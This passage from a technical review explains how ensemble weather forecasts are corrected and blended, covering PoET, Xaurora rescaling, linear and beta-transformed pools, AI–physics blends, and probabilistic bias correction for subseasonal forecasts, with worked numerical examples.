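Ben Bouallègue and colleagues trained PoET on 11-member reforecasts and tested it on ECMWF's 51-member forecasts for 2021, up to four days ahead. They compared it with linear member-by-member correction, which had separate coefficients for each grid point, lead time and time of year. Both methods lowered the CRPS for temperature by about 20%, with PoET slightly ahead. PoET kept about two thirds of its lead when its only input was temperature forecasts. The energy score for pairs of consecutive six-hour steps improved by a similar amount, which suggests that the members also remained consistent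 over time.

For rain, PoET lowered the CRPS by about 2%, and the linear method lowered it by about 1%. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues think the gain was small partly because the raw rain forecasts were already well calibrated against the reanalysis.

PoET's temperature corrections helped in much the same places as the linear method's. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues infer that PoET had mostly learned the usual error at each grid point, which the linear method can also learn. In parts of South America, Africa and Australia, PoET's corrected temperature forecasts were worse than the raw ensemble's and still biased.

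They also trained PoET on ENS-10, a public benchmark built from ECMWF reforecasts. The average CRPS values with ten members were:

| Method | Temperature at 2 m (°C) | Temperature at about 1.5 km (°C) | Geopotential at about 5.5 km (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.733 | 0.719 | 78.24 |
| EMOS | 0.749 | 0.756 | 81.74 |
| LeNet network | 0.659 | 0.674 | 74.41 |
| Earlier transformer | 0.626 | 0.665 | 74.79 |
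| PoET | 0.583 | 0.653 | 74.01 |

For temperature near the ground, PoET's score was 22% lower than EMOS's and 7% lower than the best earlier network's. EMOS was an unusually weak baseline here because it did worse than no correction. The small lead over a well-fitted linear method in the 2021 test is better evidence of what the network adds. PoET's advantage was also smaller higher in the atmosphere, and with only five ensemble members, LeNet was better for geopotential.

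The comparisons use reanalysis as the truth, and PoET would need a different architecture to train on station measurements. At the shortest lead times, PoET's spread matched its errors less well than the linear method's did. Roberts, in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, finds that attention between members can cause overdispersion, and proposes a "trajectory transformer" that applies attention across lead times instead. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) applies PoET to weekly averages and then corrects the output further.

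### Rescaling large and small features separately

A much simpler correction can help when the main fault is too little spread. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) turned Aurora, a deterministic weather network, into one that generates ensembles. Xaurora's ensemble members were too similar, especially in the first few days. The shortage of spread was generally greater for large map features than for small ones, so stretching all differences between members by the same factor would not have fixed both.

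Their correction splits each member's difference from the ensemble mean into waves of different sizes, rescales the waves and puts the map back together:

x′ₘ = x̄ + T⁻¹[ G(ℓ) · H(s) · T(xₘ − x̄) ]

T is the transform that splits a global map into waves, and T⁻¹ reverses it. The number ℓ is higher for shorter waves, and s is the lead time. Each weather variable has its own factors G and H.

Walt and colleagues fitted G to two-day forecasts from 2021. For M members, it is

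G(ℓ) = √( M/(M + 1) × E(ℓ)/V(ℓ) )

where E is the average squared error of the ensemble mean at that scale and V is the average variance of the members. The first fraction allows for the sampling error in the mean of a small ensemble. With ten members, an error of 1.10 and a variance of 0.64, G is √(0.909 × 1.10/0.64), or 1.25. Differences of that size then become 25% larger. The second factor, H, adjusts the overall spread at each lead time so that the spread-error ratio is 1.

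On forecasts for 2022, rescaling lowered the CRPS by up to 15% for temperature at two metres, with the largest gains at short lead times. The CRPS of Xaurora's three-day temperature forecasts was 11.6% higher than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble before rescaling and 0.5% higher afterwards. At ten days, where the spread had been closer to correct, the gap narrowed only from 12.4% to 9.6%. These comparisons are approximate because the two systems were scored against different estimates of the true weather.

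Rescaling keeps the shapes of weather systems, so the corrected maps look almost the same as the raw ones. But the factors are the same everywhere and in all weather. Linear member-by-member correction has the opposite limitation, since its factors can vary from place to place but do not distinguish large features from small ones. Xaurora's rescaling also leaves the ensemble mean unchanged, so any bias remains, and its forecasts are still overconfident where the members agree too closely.

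## Combining several forecasting systems

The methods described so far correct one ensemble at a time. Most weather centres can draw on several, such as a global physics ensemble, an AI ensemble and a finer regional model, which make partly different errors. Combining them often gives better forecasts than the best system alone. But averaging their probabilities, the obvious way to combine them, produces an uncalibrated forecast even when each system's forecasts are calibrated.

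### The linear pool

If one system gives a 40% chance of frost and another gives 60%, the plain average is 50%. Averaging in this way at every threshold combines whole distributions:

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + … + w_kF_k(y)

Here F₁ to F_k are the systems' distribution functions, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Statisticians call this weighted average the linear pool. Sampling from it means picking a system at random, with the weights as probabilities, and then drawing from that system's forecast. For raw ensembles, pooling means merging all the members into one ensemble and giving each a weight.

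Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, proved that a linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is always overdispersed. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature, as a departure from the seasonal average, is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + e

where X₁, X₂ and e are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. X₁ could be the effect of the wind direction, X₂ the effect of cloud, and e the part that nobody can predict. One forecaster knows only X₁ and issues a normal distribution with mean X₁ and variance 2, because X₂ and e each add a variance of 1. The other knows only X₂ and issues a normal distribution with mean X₂ and variance 2. Both forecasters are calibrated.

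The equal pool has the mean (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is (X₁ + X₂)/2 + e, which has a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Each forecaster's own error has a variance of 2, so averaging improves the central forecast. But the pooled distribution is wider than either forecast. Its variance is each forecast's variance of 2 plus the variance between their means, (X₁ − X₂)²/4, which averages 0.5. The pool's average variance is therefore 2.5, while its error variance is 1.5, which gives a spread-error ratio of √(2.5/1.5) ≈ 1.29.

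Averaging quantiles avoids part of the problem. The median of the combined forecast is the average of the two medians, its 90% quantile is the average of the two 90% quantiles, and so on. For normal distributions, this averages the means and the standard deviations. In this example, the result is a normal distribution with mean (X₁ + X₂)/2 and variance 2, which is still too wide but less so than the pool. Someone who knew both X₁ and X₂ would issue a normal distribution with mean X₁ + X₂ and variance 1.

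| Forecast | Average variance | Squared error of the mean | PIT variance | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 2 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.798 |
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.062 | 0.708 |
| Quantile average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.070 | 0.695 |
| Knowing both X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.564 |

The pool is miscalibrated, but its CRPS is still clearly better than that of either calibrated forecaster, because its more accurate mean improves the score by more than its excess spread worsens it.

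Both kinds of average also waste information. Suppose each forecaster gives a 70% chance of a warmer day than usual, which means each expects a departure of about 0.74. Someone with both pieces of information would expect 1.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and put the chance at 93%. Any average of the two forecasts still gives 70%, which would be right if both forecasters had used the same information, but here they have independent reasons to expect warmth. With enough past cases, a regression such as EMOS that takes the two means as separate predictors would estimate a coefficient of 1 for each and recover the ideal forecast.

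### Why averaging adds spread

The proof uses the fact that, for any observation, the pool's PIT value is the weighted average of its components' PIT values. If the components are calibrated, their PIT values each have a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, and the average has a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated. The pool's PIT values therefore cluster near the middle, producing the humped histogram of an overdispersed forecast. In the example, the two forecasters' PIT values have a correlation of 0.48, and the pool's PIT variance is 0.062.

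The same averaging can help when the component forecasts have too little spread. Their PIT values cluster near 0 and 1, and averaging moves them towards the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pooling has been so successful in practice, where most component forecasts are overconfident. Once post-processing has removed the overconfidence, the spread that averaging adds makes the combined forecast too wide.

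### Narrowing the pool

The spread-adjusted linear pool rescales each component before averaging. It multiplies all distances from the component's median μᵢ by the same factor c:

G(y) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c)

Setting c below 1 narrows the components, and c = 1 gives the ordinary pool. In the example, c = 0.73 brings the PIT variance back to 1/12. The average variance becomes 1.57, close to the squared error of 1.5.

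The beta-transformed linear pool leaves the components alone and adjusts the pooled probabilities:

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + w_kF_k(y))

B is the distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, B leaves the pooled probabilities unchanged. If both are 2, B(p) is 3p² − 2p³. A pooled probability of 10% then becomes 2.8%, 50% stays the same and 90% becomes 97.2%, so the forecast distribution gets narrower. Unequal parameters also shift the distribution up or down, which can correct a bias. Both methods estimate their parameters and the weights from past forecasts and observations.

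Gneiting and Ranjan call a method flexibly dispersive if, for any continuous distribution of the observation and any set of component forecasts from a given class, some choice of parameters gives a PIT variance of exactly 1/12. The beta-transformed pool has this property if the forecasts and the observation cover the same range of values. The linear pool does not, because it cannot narrow components that are all too wide. The spread-adjusted pool also lacks it, because when every component is far too warm, nearly all PIT values lie below 0.5 whatever the value of c, and values between 0 and 0.5 cannot have a variance above 1/16.

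The property guarantees only that some choice of parameters gives the right dispersion, which is much weaker than calibration. If half of all PIT values were 0.21 and the other half 0.79, their variance would be about 1/12, but the histogram would be two spikes. The property also doesn't guarantee that parameters fitted to a limited record will be the right ones. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* when they conclude from this property that the beta-transformed pool will be calibrated.

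A combined forecast with the right dispersion may still not have the best score. In the example, the spread-adjusted pool with c = 0.73 has an average CRPS of 0.700, slightly worse than the 0.695 of the overdispersed quantile average.

The adjustments can improve real forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan combined two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport from the eight members of the University of Washington ensemble. They turned each member into a normal distribution, then fitted the pools to 500 days and tested them on 559 later ones. The linear pool's forecasts had a typical standard deviation of 2.15 °C, compared with 1.79 °C for the spread-adjusted pool and 1.77 °C for the beta-transformed pool. They scored the forecasts by the average logarithm of the forecast density at the observation, where higher is better. The best single member scored −2.041, the linear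 pool −2.010, the spread-adjusted pool −1.961 and the beta-transformed pool −1.960.

Bayesian model averaging, which fits the width of its components together with their weights, scored −1.963 on the same data. The joint fit gave each component a standard deviation of 1.57 °C, whereas fitting the members one at a time gave 1.96 to 2.21 °C. The joint fit therefore narrows the components, much as the factor c does.

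### When the extra parameters do harm

Combination methods with more parameters need more training data. Cunen and colleagues, who wanted to predict the date of the first hard freeze in Norway, simulated two sources of information much like the two forecasters above. With 1,000 years of training data, the beta-transformed pool was better calibrated than the linear pool, which was overdispersed. With 20 years, which is closer to what long-range forecasters have, the beta-transformed pool was underdispersed. When there were only 20 years of data and one source was much less informative than the other, every way of combining them did worse than the better source alone.

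Baran and Lerch found the same weakness when they pooled two EMOS wind forecasts, one using a truncated normal distribution and the other a log-normal. At ten Hungarian cities, with 43 days of training data, the linear pool matched the better component's CRPS of 0.735 m/s. The spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools scored slightly worse, at 0.737 and 0.738, although both include the linear pool as a special case. Baran and Lerch suspect overfitting. At 101 stations in the western United States, all three pools scored 1.110 or 1.111, slightly better than either component.

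Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review more than fifty years of research and find that an equally weighted average is hard to beat. Weights fitted to past errors should do better in theory, but errors in estimating them can outweigh the gain. How well an equally weighted average works depends on whether its component forecasts are accurate and differ from one another.

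### Averaging repeated trainings of one network

The same problem arises when researchers train several copies of a neural network from different random starts and combine their forecasts.

Suppose that the unpredictable part of the temperature has a variance of 1, and that the randomness of training adds an independent error with a variance of 0.1 to each network's mean. A calibrated network then forecasts a variance of 1.1. Averaging the means of ten networks reduces the error variance to 1.01. But the linear pool of their forecasts has a variance of 1.19, because it adds the disagreement among the networks to variances that already include it. Averaging the networks' quantiles instead leaves the forecast variance at 1.1.

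Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared the two kinds of average in simulations and on German wind gusts. They used the DRN, the Bernstein network and a third network that assigns a probability to each of several wind-speed ranges. Besides plain quantile averaging, they tried versions that add a constant to the averaged quantiles, multiply them by a factor, or do both. They fitted these corrections to validation data held out from training.

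In a simulation where the DRN's normal distribution was the right choice, plain quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between a typical single network and the ideal forecast, while the linear pool closed at most 2.5%. In another simulation, the true distribution was skewed, which the DRN's normal distribution could not represent. The linear pool did better there, but no averaging method fully corrected the error.

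For the wind gusts, 100 networks of each type were trained, and random subsets of 2 to 40 were combined. The linear pool lowered the CRPS of the DRN and the Bernstein network by up to 1.6%, and quantile averaging lowered it further. The versions with an added constant scored best but increased the bias of the median, because gusts were slightly stronger in the validation data than in the test data. Most of the improvement came from the first ten networks, and using more than 20 added little.

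Schulz and Lerch prefer averaging quantiles only for copies of the same model trained on the same data. If two forecasts have means of 7 and 10 °C and each has a standard deviation of 1 °C, averaging their quantiles gives a single peak at 8.5 °C, while the linear pool keeps both peaks. The single peak is more sensible if the forecasts come from two copies of one network that differ only because of random initialization. If they come from two weather models that differ on whether a front will have passed by noon, 8.5 °C may be less likely than either 7 or 10 °C, and the linear pool describes the situation better.

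### Adding an AI ensemble to a regional physics ensemble

Researchers at the University of Exeter and the Met Office, the British weather service, tested a blend of this second kind in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They combined 50 members from ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS, on a grid of about 25 km, with 18 from MOGREPS-UK, a physics ensemble that covers the United Kingdom on a 2.2 km grid. The 18 MOGREPS-UK members came from six runs started an hour apart, with three from each run.

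The forecasts covered midnight temperature one to five days ahead and were checked at 112 observing stations from November 2024 to January 2025. After an adjustment for station height, each ensemble's forecast was expressed as the share of its members above each whole degree from −10 to 30 °C. The blend is a linear pool of these shares, with a weight of 80% for the ensemble with the better CRPS at each lead time and 20% for the other.

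MOGREPS-UK was the better ensemble for the first four days and AIFS-CRPS on the fifth. The blend beat both on all five days. On day one it beat MOGREPS-UK almost everywhere in the country, even though AIFS-CRPS alone was worse than MOGREPS-UK at most stations. The blend also did better for wind speed, and for temperature in July 2025.

The gain came mainly from better distinguishing days when a threshold was exceeded from days when it was not. The probabilities were about as reliable as those from the better ensemble. Blending also reduced the underdispersion of the raw ensembles, as expected from the argument about PIT values.

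### How much the differences between models matter

A weaker model can improve a stronger one because of a simple property of the CRPS. For a linear pool,

CRPS of the pool = Σᵢ wᵢCRPSᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ, with Cᵢⱼ = ∫ (Fᵢ(t) − Fⱼ(t))² dt

The first sum is the weighted average of the separate scores. The second sum grows with the distance between the forecast distributions. It is never negative, so the pool cannot score worse than the weighted average of its components. For the two forecasters who each have half of the information, the average score is 0.798, C is 0.359 and both weights are one half. The pool therefore scores 0.798 − 0.359/4 = 0.708, as in the table.

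The pool can still be worse than its best component. If two ensembles have CRPS values of 1.0 and 1.2, and C is 0.4, a pool with weights of 80% and 20% scores 1.04 − 0.064 = 0.976, which is better than either ensemble. With equal weights, it scores 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0, the same as the better ensemble.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used this formula to examine whether the blend improved because one ensemble came from AI. They also tested two other blends, one of MOGREPS-UK and the IFS (ECMWF's physics ensemble) and one of the IFS and AIFS-CRPS. For forecasts two days ahead, the difference term equalled about 12% of the blend's CRPS for MOGREPS-UK with AIFS-CRPS, 11% for MOGREPS-UK with the IFS, and 9% for the two ECMWF ensembles. AIFS-CRPS was trained on reanalysis that ECMWF produced with a version of the IFS, which may explain why those two ensembles resemble each other more than one would expect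 from their designs.

The two blends with MOGREPS-UK had almost the same overall skill, and the blend of the two ECMWF ensembles was worse at almost all lead times. The average scores of the components mattered more than their diversity in the breakdown by Sop Nkuiate and colleagues, although they stress the value of diverse models. The blends with MOGREPS-UK were better largely because they gave most of the weight to the best ensemble. A blend of all three, with 50% for MOGREPS-UK, 30% for the IFS and 20% for AIFS-CRPS, did best from day two to day five.

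Sop Nkuiate and colleagues chose the weights from the CRPS in the same three months on which they tested the blend, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The bias is probably small for the 80/20 blends, where they chose only which ensemble got the larger weight, but it could be larger for the three-way blend. A forecaster would have to set the weights from earlier data, and could get them wrong around day five, where the ranking changes.

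Part of the gain may also come from ensemble size, because the scores are not adjusted for it. With the standard CRPS, a calibrated 18-member ensemble scores about 5.6% worse on average than a very large one, and a 50-member ensemble scores 2% worse. Adding 50 members to 18 would therefore improve the score a little even if both ensembles came from the same model.

### Calibrating before and after blending

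If pooling calibrated forecasts makes them too wide, calibrating the pool again should help. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested this with a different pair, AIFS-CRPS and the Met Office's global ensemble, MOGREPS-G, weighted equally. They fitted EMOS to each ensemble at every site and lead time, using data from October 2024. They then blended the corrected forecasts, turned the result back into ensemble members and applied EMOS again.

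EMOS improved AIFS-CRPS about as much as it improved the physics ensemble. The blend of corrected forecasts had a lower CRPS than the blend of raw ones, and the second round of EMOS lowered it further, most clearly at short lead times. The experiment did not include MOGREPS-UK, so it does not show how much the 80/20 blend would gain. A month of training data is also short for fitting EMOS separately at each site.

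The second round of EMOS corrects the width of the pool but also removes any second peak. An alternative would be the beta-transformed pool, which can narrow the distribution without forcing it into a fixed shape.

### Blending in a single AI forecast

A model that produces only one forecast can also contribute to a blend. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) combined the deterministic version of AIFS, which preceded the AI ensemble, with ECMWF's physics ensemble and its single high-resolution physics forecast. They tested the result at 569 Australian weather stations from April to July 2024.

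A single forecast, such as 21 °C, implies that the probability of exceeding any threshold is either 0 or 1. Trotta and colleagues therefore used "fuzzy thresholding", which turns the distance between the forecast and a threshold into a number between 0 and 1. For a threshold of 20 °C, a forecast just above 20 °C gets a value near 0.5, and one far above it gets a value near 1. These values are not yet reliable probabilities, so they are calibrated separately for each threshold. The method sorts the previous 30 days of forecasts into seven groups by value and finds how often the threshold was exceeded in each group. A line through the seven resulting points then converts new values into calibrated probabilities.

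After this post-processing, the single AI forecast had a CRPS similar to the physics ensemble's for temperature and dew point (a measure of humidity) in the first few days. The post-processing used past errors to estimate the forecast's uncertainty, which the AI model does not do itself.

Trotta and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the squared error at each lead time, then smoothed them because they jumped from hour to hour. They fitted the weights on one half of the period and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves, so no forecast was tested on the data used to set its weights. This test is stricter than the one in the Met Office study.

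For temperature and humidity, AIFS generally received the largest weight early in the forecast. Overall, the blend of all three systems had a significantly lower squared error and CRPS than the blend of the two physics systems, even where AIFS was not the best single forecast. The physics-only blend had a CRPS close to that of its better component, so the AI forecast added information that the second physics forecast did not.

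The three-way blend was also less sharp than the two-way blend, as expected in theory for a linear pool. All the forecasts had similar reliability at 12 hours, the only lead time examined. Trotta and colleagues suggest recalibrating the blend to recover some sharpness.

### A network that chooses the weights

Fixed weights ignore the fact that one model may be better over the sea and another over mountains. Mixture of Weather Experts, which Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues (2025), in *MoWE*, developed at Pennsylvania State University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses a network to set separate weights for every point on the globe. It combines three AI weather models, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FCN3:

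Ŷ = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + W₃E₃ + b

E₁ to E₃ are the models' forecast maps, W₁ to W₃ are maps of weights, and b is a map of corrections for errors that the models share. All multiplication is point by point. A gating network computes the weights from all three forecasts and the lead time. It cuts the stacked maps into small squares and uses attention to relate the squares to one another. It then produces one weight for each model, variable and grid point, and a final function makes the three weights at each point add to 1.

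Chakraborty and colleagues trained the gating network on forecasts for 1980 to 2014, up to two days ahead, to minimise the squared error against reanalysis. On forecasts for 2015, the network's root-mean-square error two days ahead was up to 10% lower than that of the best single model. It was also more accurate than a plain average of the three models for every variable and lead time tested. The network has only 25 million parameters, and a version with 9 million was less than 1% worse.

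At six hours, the network gave most of the weight to Aurora, the most accurate of the three. At 24 and 48 hours, it spread the weight more evenly, in patterns that partly followed coastlines and continents.

Part of the 10% comes from averaging itself rather than from choosing well among the models. From about one to two days ahead, even the plain average beat each single model, because averaging cancels part of their errors, as it does in an ensemble mean. FCN3 was also at a disadvantage because it is designed to produce an ensemble, and the comparison used only one of its members, which has a larger error than the mean of many.

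The combined forecast is a single map with no measure of uncertainty, and the weights don't provide one. Equal weights may mean that three models agree and are all reliable, or that they disagree and none deserves more trust. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an optional noise input that could generate an ensemble, but their results are for the deterministic version.

Averaging can also remove real features from the map. Suppose one model forecasts a storm with winds of 20 m/s over town A and only 5 m/s over town B, and another forecasts the reverse. If both are equally likely to be right, the average of 12.5 m/s in each town has the lowest expected squared error, 112.5 summed over the two towns, compared with 225 for choosing either model's forecast. But the averaged map shows no storm, and a crane operator who stops work at 15 m/s would see no reason to stop in either town. A linear pool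 of the same two forecasts would give each town a 50% chance of 20 m/s.

Training on squared error may already have smoothed the maps that go into the average. Trotta and colleagues point to another cause of smoothness in networks that pass information between neighbouring points on a graph, where each additional layer can make the features of different points more alike. Their post-processing restored much of the visible detail by correcting the forecasts towards an analysis on a grid of about 4 km. But this correction mostly adds the fixed effects of hills and coasts, and cannot restore a storm that the averaging has removed.

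## Correcting probabilities directly, two to six weeks ahead

The corrections described so far need a forecast with a useful signal. Two to six weeks ahead, a range forecasters call subseasonal, the signal is weak. Most of the information in the starting state disappears after about two weeks, while the slow influence of the ocean and land surface is still small, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). Much of the remaining skill comes from large events that happen only a few times a year. One is the Madden–Julian oscillation, an area of rain and wind that travels eastward around the tropics over one to two months. Another is a sudden warming of the stratosphere above the pole, which can affect the weather below for weeks.

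Errors also build up because a model reaches week four through many short steps, each starting from the slightly wrong result of the last. ECMWF designed AIFS-SUBS, a subseasonal relative of AIFS ENS, to advance 24 hours per step instead of six, so it needs a quarter as many steps. Even so, both physics and AI ensembles often do worse than climatology at this range, especially outside the tropics. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues address this with probabilistic bias correction (PBC) in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*. PBC corrects the probabilities obtained by counting ensemble members and leaves the members themselves unchanged.

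### Scoring a weak signal

Subseasonal forecasts usually give probabilities for a few broad bins. The thresholds between five bins, called quintiles, divide past weather at that place and time of year into equal fifths. The ranked probability score (RPS) is a version of the CRPS for bins:

RPS = Σₖ (F(k) − O(k))²

F(k) is the forecast probability of a value below threshold k, and O(k) is 1 if the observed value was below it and 0 otherwise. The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares the total over many dates and places with that of a climatological forecast, which gives every bin 20%:

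RPSS = 1 − (total RPS of the forecast)/(total RPS of climatology)

A perfect forecast scores 1, climatology scores 0, and a negative score is worse than climatology.

Most scores in this field are below 0.1. For a calibrated forecast, an RPSS of 0.03 means the probabilities at the four thresholds typically differ from the climatological ones by about 8 percentage points, for example 28% instead of 20%.

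Sampling noise and bias can easily mask a signal this weak. Sampling noise alone gives a calibrated 51-member ensemble with no signal an RPSS of about −0.02. Bias can lower the score more. If the ensemble puts an average probability of 35% below the lowest threshold when 20% would be right, that error alone lowers the RPSS by about 0.03.

### Probabilistic bias correction at one grid point

PBC works separately at each point of a 1.5° grid. In this invented example, a 100-member ensemble forecasts the week's total rainfall three weeks ahead. The columns give the probability of a total below each threshold:

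| | 5 mm | 12 mm | 20 mm | 35 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% |
| Average past forecast | 12% | 30% | 50% | 73% |
| Past frequency | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Debias++ | 18% | 35% | 55% | 77% |
| Persistence++ | 16% | 33% | 53% | 75% |
| PBC | 17% | 34% | 54% | 76% |

The raw ensemble nearly always favours a wet week. At this time of year, it has given totals below 5 mm an average probability of 12%, but they occurred 20% of the time. The first correction, Debias++, adds this 8-point difference to the current forecast of 10%, and separately adjusts the probability at each of the other thresholds. It calculates the averages from the past 20 years, using dates within 14, 28 or 35 days of the same day of the year, whichever window scored best over the previous three years.

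The second correction, Persistence++, starts again from the raw forecast. It uses a linear regression for each grid point and threshold:

P = β₀ + β₁C + β₂O₁ + β₃O₂ + β₄F

C is the share of the past 20 years in which the value was below the threshold on this date, and F is the ensemble's probability. O₁ is 1 if the value was below the threshold in the latest complete week and 0 otherwise, and O₂ is the same for a week further back. Suppose that, for the 5 mm threshold, least squares gives an intercept of 0.05 and coefficients of 0.3 for C, 0.1 for O₁, 0.05 for O₂ and 0.5 for F. If C is 0.20, F is 0.10 and both recent weeks were wet, the corrected probability is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.16. The coefficient of 0.5 halves the effect of week-to-week swings in the ensemble's probability, which helps when those swings are larger than the ensemble's skill justifies.

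Because each threshold has its own correction, the corrected probabilities can contradict each other, such as 52% below 12 mm but only 48% below 20 mm. PBC then uses isotonic regression to find the closest set of probabilities that never decreases as the threshold rises, in this case 50% for both. This step cannot worsen the RPS, whatever the weather, because the observed zeros and ones never decrease either. Moving the forecast to the nearest non-decreasing set brings it closer to every such set, including the observed one.

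Finally, PBC averages the two corrected forecasts. In the example, the five bins get probabilities of 17, 17, 20, 22 and 24%, so the forecast still favours a wet week, but less strongly than the raw ensemble. If these probabilities are right, the expected RPS is 0.796 for PBC, 0.806 for climatology and 0.821 for the raw ensemble. The RPSS is therefore 0.012 for PBC and −0.019 for the raw ensemble, which favoured a wet week too strongly.

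### Gains over physics and AI forecasts

Weather centres already remove some bias at this range by comparing each member with thresholds from the model's own reforecasts. If a model usually produces too much rain, its thresholds are too high as well, and the two errors largely cancel. Guan and colleagues tested PBC against ECMWF forecasts debiased in this way, and also applied it to AIFS-SUBS and to a subseasonal version of PoET, the transformer that corrects all members together. The ranges cover week three (days 19 to 25) and week four (days 26 to 32):

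| Comparison forecast | Test years | Variable | RPSS without PBC | Gain with PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | Temperature | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% |
| Debiased ECMWF | 2016–2024 | Pressure | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% |
| PoET | 2024 | Temperature | 0.16–0.19 | 5–7% |
| PoET | 2024 | Pressure | 0.08–0.10 | 15–23% |
| PoET | 2024 | Rain | 0.03–0.04 | 68–98% |
| AIFS-SUBS | 2025 | Average of all three | 0.03 | About 100% |

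For rain, the raw ECMWF ensemble had an RPSS of 0.023. PBC tripled that score, while operational debiasing lowered it to almost zero. PBC's rain forecasts were better than the debiased ones in 98% of grid cells, and its temperature and pressure forecasts were better in about 90%.

The percentage gains are large because the baseline scores are low. For temperature, the gain over debiased ECMWF is about 0.03 on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1. Paul (2026) presented PBC to *Popular Science* readers in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, but the tests stop at day 32 and the scores are far from what most people would call reliable.

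Guan and colleagues also tested the parts of PBC separately. On ECMWF forecasts, Persistence++ and Debias++ both significantly improved on the raw ensemble for every variable and lead time. Persistence++ alone also beat operational debiasing in every case except week-four pressure, while Debias++ added less. On PoET's output, Debias++ alone helped in every case, but Persistence++ did better for rain, probably because PoET does not use recent observations. Isotonic regression made little difference because the probabilities were usually valid already. Averaging the two corrections gave the most consistent gains.

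The results for ECMWF's physics ensemble are the most reliable because they cover nine years. The results for PoET and AIFS-SUBS cover only one year each, and ECMWF warns that one year is too short to assess a subseasonal model fully because much of the skill comes from a few events.

### Extreme weather and floods

Five bins are too coarse for extremes, so Guan and colleagues retrained PBC with 20 bins of 5% each and evaluated its forecasts for the highest and lowest bins. They used the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast with climatology as the RPSS does, but for a single event. In week three, PBC improved on the debiased ECMWF score by 51% for extreme heat, from 0.07, and by 39% for extremely high pressure, from 0.05. It also produced positive skill for extreme rain and for the lowest 5% of each variable, where the debiased forecasts had little or none.

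They then scored forecasts of the wettest 5% of weeks in a 20° by 20° box centred on each of about 2,400 floods from 2016 to 2026. The raw ensemble scored 0.04 to 0.06, and PBC raised this by 76 to 92%. For the 88 most severe floods, PBC raised scores of 0.04 to 0.07 by 86 to 150%. Operational debiasing reduced the score to near zero for the full set of floods and did not improve it for the severe ones.

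The flood scores are weaker evidence than the global ones because they include only weeks when a flood began. Suppose very heavy rain fell in 15% of the grid cells in these boxes. A forecaster who always gave it a 15% chance would have a skill score of about 0.07 there without knowing anything about a particular week, but would raise far too many alarms in other weeks. The global scores for extreme rain include those other weeks. The boxes are also up to 2,200 km across, so a good score does not mean that PBC predicted which river would flood.

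### The AI Weather Quest

In August 2025, ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest, a contest for subseasonal forecasts. Every week, teams submit global probabilities for five bins of temperature, pressure and rain in weeks three and four. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* scores them by RPSS against an early release of the ERA5 reanalysis. To qualify for a seasonal ranking, a team must submit forecasts from the same model every week for 13 weeks.

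Guan, Mouatadid and their co-workers entered as MicroEnsemble. Their main model, MicroDuet, combines PBC applied to ECMWF's ensemble with PBC applied to PoET. Based on scores from 2024, they averaged the two versions equally for temperature and used only the ECMWF version for rain and only the PoET version for pressure. According to the team's notes on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page, the ECMWF version of PBC used fewer than four graphics processors, while PoET used at least 64.

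In autumn 2025, MicroDuet beat 34 other teams on all three variables at both lead times. Its RPSS for rain was 0.06 to 0.07, while the debiased forecasts from each of the six weather centres were worse than climatology. An average of those six physics models had positive skill, but MicroDuet's score was twice as high in week three and three times as high in week four.

MicroDuet also had the best average score at both lead times in winter 2025–26. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (*The AI Weather Quest*, 2026) analysed both seasons and found MicroDuet significantly better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for every variable and lead time. The best purely AI model, a version of AIFS, had a clear advantage only for rain. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026) issued their contest forecasts with 200 members, so sampling noise can explain little of the remaining gap.

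A much simpler correction also did well that winter. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center entered LPM, which averages two sets of probabilities from the same ECMWF ensemble. The first set uses the model's own thresholds. The second uses thresholds from reanalysis, after subtracting the average error of the last few weeks for temperature and pressure. For rain, LPM corrects only the thresholds, yet ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) reports a week-three RPSS of 0.065 for LPM, compared with 0.013 for ECMWF's own forecast. LPM was worse than ECMWF for pressure.

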